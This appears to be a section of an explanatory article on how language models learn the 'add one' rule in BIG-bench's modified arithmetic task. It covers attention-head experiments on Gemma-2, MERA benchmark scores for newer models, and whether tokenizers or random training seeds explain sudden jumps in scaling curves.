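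OpenAI shut down the GPT-3 and InstructGPT models on January 4, 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page, so outside researchers can no longer run the missing tests on them. The company had scheduled two replacements, babbage-002 and davinci-002, to shut down on September 28, 2026, and no longer lists them among upcoming shutdowns. LaMDA's published outputs may still allow a partial test. If they include answers to modified arithmetic, researchers could count how often each LaMDA model wrote the ordinary result in the plus-one subtasks, which would separate failures of addition from failures to apply the rule.

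## Experiments on how models learn the added 1

OpenAI never let outsiders examine GPT-3's internal workings, but researchers can download many newer models and study theirs. Ye and colleagues did this in their 2025 study of off-by-one addition, which applies the plus-one rule to sums written with an equals sign.

### Six models, up to 32 examples

The experiments used Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B, Qwen-2.5 7B, Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Phi-4 14B, where "7B" means 7 billion parameters. The 100 test questions had numbers from 0 to 999, and each followed up to 32 worked examples. No example had the same answer as the question, so a model couldn't succeed by copying an answer from the examples.

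All six models learned the rule to some degree, and more examples always helped. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples. With more examples, the models gave the ordinary sum less often.

Mistral and Gemma-2 did better when the right answer appeared among the examples, which suggests that they partly rely on copying. Copying is a minor concern for the BIG-bench additions, because five examples rarely include the right answer by chance.

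Adding 1 is one of the easier changes to learn. In tests of Gemma-2 and Llama-3, accuracy tended to fall as the added number got larger.

Five of the six models have fewer than 13 billion parameters, so 13 billion is not a fixed minimum for learning the rule. A smaller GPT-3 might still have failed to learn it, because newer models train on far more text. The Qwen2.5 family trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, according to MERA's *Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct* (2024), 60 times as many as GPT-3.

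### How Gemma-2 adds the 1

All these models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Gemma-2 9B has 42 layers with 16 heads each, or 672 in total.

Ye and colleagues used path patching to find the heads responsible for the added 1. They ran the model on two prompts that differ only in the answers shown, "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=" and "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". Then they ran the second prompt again, but replaced one head's output with its output from the first prompt and let the change reach only a chosen later part of the model. If this moved the model's preference from 7 towards 6, the head had contributed to the added 1.

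The search identified 18 heads in three groups, which Ye and colleagues believe work as follows:

1. By the equals sign in "1+1=", the model has already prepared the answer 2. The next token is 3. At that position, eight heads look back at the equals sign and register the mismatch.
2. At the end of "3+3=", the model has prepared 6. Six other heads look back at the answers in the examples, retrieve the mismatch and pass on an instruction to add 1.
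3. Four heads in the last two layers combine this with the model's other information, and the model answers 7.

They call this mechanism "function induction", after a simpler one called an induction head. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to continue with "B". An induction head copies a token, whereas the heads in Gemma-2 carry over an operation and apply it to a new number.

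The second step has the best support. The evidence for the first step is less direct, because it comes mostly from what the heads attend to and how they influence the second group. Some independent evidence supports the order of the steps. When Ye and colleagues read off the model's provisional answer after each layer, the answers for the two prompts began to diverge clearly only after layer 25, which fits a model that first adds normally and then applies the extra 1.

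### Replacing six heads

In the clearest test, Ye and colleagues disabled the six heads in the second group by replacing their outputs with those from the ordinary-addition prompt. With 16 examples, the intact model got 86% of off-by-one questions right. After the replacement, the score dropped to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six randomly chosen heads had little effect.

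Researchers can switch off a rule-learning step in Gemma-2 without damaging its ability to add. The control subtasks in BIG-bench can separate rule learning from addition only statistically, by comparing scores on different questions.

Ye and colleagues also added the heads' outputs to a prompt without addition, such as "2=2, 3=", which a model would normally continue with 3. Each head shifted the answer differently, for instance by favoring the next number up or suppressing the original number. Nine heads together (the six plus three weaker ones) produced the full effect of adding 1.

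These experiments on Gemma-2 used single-digit numbers, which are much easier to add than the numbers in BIG-bench. Path patching found similar groups of heads in Llama-3 with numbers up to 999, and in Llama-2 and Mistral with single digits. The drop from 86% to 0% is a result for Gemma-2 only.

The 18 heads are only part of the mechanism. With all other heads disabled, they recovered 78% of the shift from the ordinary answer to the altered one, and on average the model still slightly favored 6 over 7. Adding six heads raised the 78% to 89%. Ye and colleagues left the MLP layers, the model's other main components, for future work, although early tests suggested that these matter too.

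The same six heads also help with other altered tasks, such as shifting the letter of a multiple-choice answer from A to B. They work less well when the change applies only sometimes, as in base-8 addition, where some sums look the same as in base 10 and others need a correction. Even with 32 examples, Gemma-2 failed to correct the digits properly in more than 80% of the cases that needed a correction. The rule in modified arithmetic is simpler, because the added 1 applies to every question in a plus-one subtask.

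How to interpret the GPT-3 plot depends on the number of examples in the prompt. On single-digit sums, Gemma-2 scored 33% with four examples and 86% with 16. A model like Gemma-2 would therefore do much better if the "2-shot" prompt contained 17 completed sums instead of five.

None of this shows how the mechanism develops as models grow. Ye and colleagues studied fully trained models of similar size and leave the question of how it forms during training to future work. They cite earlier research suggesting that related heads develop from ordinary induction heads. If the same happens here, the ability to add the 1 could build on something that much smaller models already have. It is unknown whether GPT-3 used such heads.

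### Later scores on modified arithmetic

MERA has tested many newer models on its Russian version of the task. It publishes only a combined score for the control and plus-one questions, but a high combined score still implies a minimum score on the plus-one questions. If there are equal numbers of each, a model with an overall score of S must score at least 2S − 1 on the plus-one questions, because it can't score above 100% on the controls.

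The table applies this formula to results from Fenogenova and colleagues and from MERA's pages *GPT4o-mini* (2024), *Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* (2024), *GPT4o* (2024), *DeepSeek-V3-0324* (2025), *GPT-5.4* (2026) and *Qwen3.6-27B* (2026).

| Model | Overall score | Lowest possible plus-one score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | 36.7% | 0% |
| davinci-002 | 47.6% | 0% |
| Llama-2 13B | 48.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.5% | 0% |
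| Mistral 7B | 51.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.5% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 81.2% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 100% | 100% |

The last column gives only a minimum. Llama-2 7B's whole score could have come from the controls, but the model learned the added 1 in the off-by-one experiments, so it probably got some plus-one questions right too. The result for davinci-002, OpenAI's replacement for the original GPT-3 models, is harder to interpret because its score of 47.6% is consistent with never adding the 1.

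By spring 2026, the best models had solved the task. The comparison with earlier models isn't quite fair, because MERA ran GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort and let Qwen3.6 write up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-4o had to answer on a single line.

Scores for different sizes of one family are more useful for the dispute about sudden jumps. MERA's page for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, together with *Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct* (2024), *Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct* (2024) and the 72-billion page, gives this series:

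| Parameters | Overall score |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 6.4% |
| 3 billion | 31.8% |
| 32 billion | 62.8% |
| 72 billion | 66.5% |

These results show no long flat stretch near zero, and the rise starts well below 13 billion parameters. But four models are too few to rule out a jump between them, and a different team submitted the result for the 32-billion-parameter model.

The smallest model's score also shows that the added 1 is not the only difficulty in the task. The model scored 85% on MERA's separate test of simple arithmetic but only 6.4% overall on this task, so it got at most 12.8% of the control questions right. The harder sums, the unfamiliar arrow or the Russian instructions could each be responsible.

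Size alone doesn't guarantee a good score. Of the 19 models that Fenogenova and colleagues tested, 14 scored 0.1% or less, including two with 13 billion parameters. Those two also scored below 3% on simple arithmetic, so we can't tell from their failure whether they could learn the rule.

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialized for mathematics scored exactly 0 on modified arithmetic but 42.9% on multi-step arithmetic, according to MERA's *Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct* (2024). The general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size scored 66.5%. The most likely explanation for the 0 is that the math model wrote something besides the number, which exact-match scoring counts as wrong.

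### Irregular number tokens

A participant in an online discussion attributed the sudden jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic to its tokenizer, which splits numbers irregularly. On this view, the sums are easy, but the model must first learn which digits each token stands for. The token for 681, for example, has no visible connection to the tokens for 680 or 81. The participant argued that the score rises sharply once the model has learned enough of these connections, and predicted that models trained on single digits or characters would improve more smoothly and that much smaller ones would match the largest GPT-3.

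As a simple test, Akyürek and Akyürek separated the digits in prompts to Codex, a version of GPT-3 for programming. Codex then failed at addition when given a few examples. This is evidence against the idea that GPT-3 could already add well and only needed clearer input. It doesn't test the main prediction, which is about models given separate digits throughout training.

Other experiments do show that the way a tokenizer splits numbers affects arithmetic. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every number of up to three digits and split longer ones from the left, so 1135 becomes 113 and 5. In 614 + 521 = 1135, the answer's first token therefore covers different decimal places from the tokens 614 and 521. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that this hurts accuracy and that splitting from the right, into 1 and 135, helps. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer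 Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens consistently gave better arithmetic.

Models do not need single-digit tokens to do arithmetic well, however. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Llama-3 8B, which has tokens for whole three-digit numbers, scored 100% on simple addition, while Gemma-2 9B, which reads single digits, scored 98.5%. The study also found that models with multi-digit tokens still process the digits separately internally. These models seem to have learned which digits each token contains, as the tokenization explanation requires.

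Reading numbers one digit at a time may even be a disadvantage for the added 1. Ye and colleagues found that Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5, which both read numbers this way, got worse at off-by-one addition as the numbers grew longer, while Llama-3 performed about equally well at all lengths. Differences in training could also explain this result.

The tokenization explanation is plausible for the ordinary-arithmetic part of GPT-3's jump, but these experiments mostly compare accuracy, not how accuracy rises with model size. The direct test would be to train the same series of models twice, once with GPT-3's tokenizer and once with a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits, and compare their accuracy curves on modified arithmetic.

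### Different results from different random starts

Luck in training could also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers, varying the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

The two tasks were counting and addition. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, with markers to help match up the digits, and were tested on 40-digit numbers.

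Because runs of the same size split into successes and failures, the most common result jumped from one to the other as the models grew, while the average rose more gradually. Suppose a successful run scores 80%, a failed one scores 0%, and the chance of success rises steadily across five sizes:

| Size | Chance of success | Average score | One possible set of single runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
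| 1 | 10% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 24% | 0% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 4 | 70% | 56% | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | 72% | 80% |

A researcher who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump at size 3, even though nothing special happens at that size. With other seeds, the jump could come earlier or later. Zhao and colleagues found both abrupt and nearly straight curves in their runs.

The experiments did show one real threshold. Highly successful addition runs appeared suddenly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer in the series that varied width. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so an estimate of the threshold from a single series of models could easily be too high.

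Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the answer token that was hardest for each model. This continuous metric reflects gradual improvement, but the runs still split into two groups, so exact-match scoring didn't cause the split on these tasks.

The researchers saw something similar in a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and output layer, then retrained it with 80 seeds on a mix of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the right format. The others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or higher.

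The overall training loss showed no such split between runs. This is a problem for the idea that a model's loss determines its abilities, since runs with similar losses may learn different things.

These results may not carry over to GPT-3's curve. The addition experiment tested whether models could handle longer numbers than they had trained on, which is a different problem from learning a new rule from examples. The function-induction results also look more gradual, since several heads each contribute part of the added 1 and accuracy grows with the number of examples. Measuring how much chance affected GPT-3's result would require training several 13-billion-parameter models that differ only in their random seeds. Zhao and colleagues used small and partly reset models because repeated training at large scale is too expensive.
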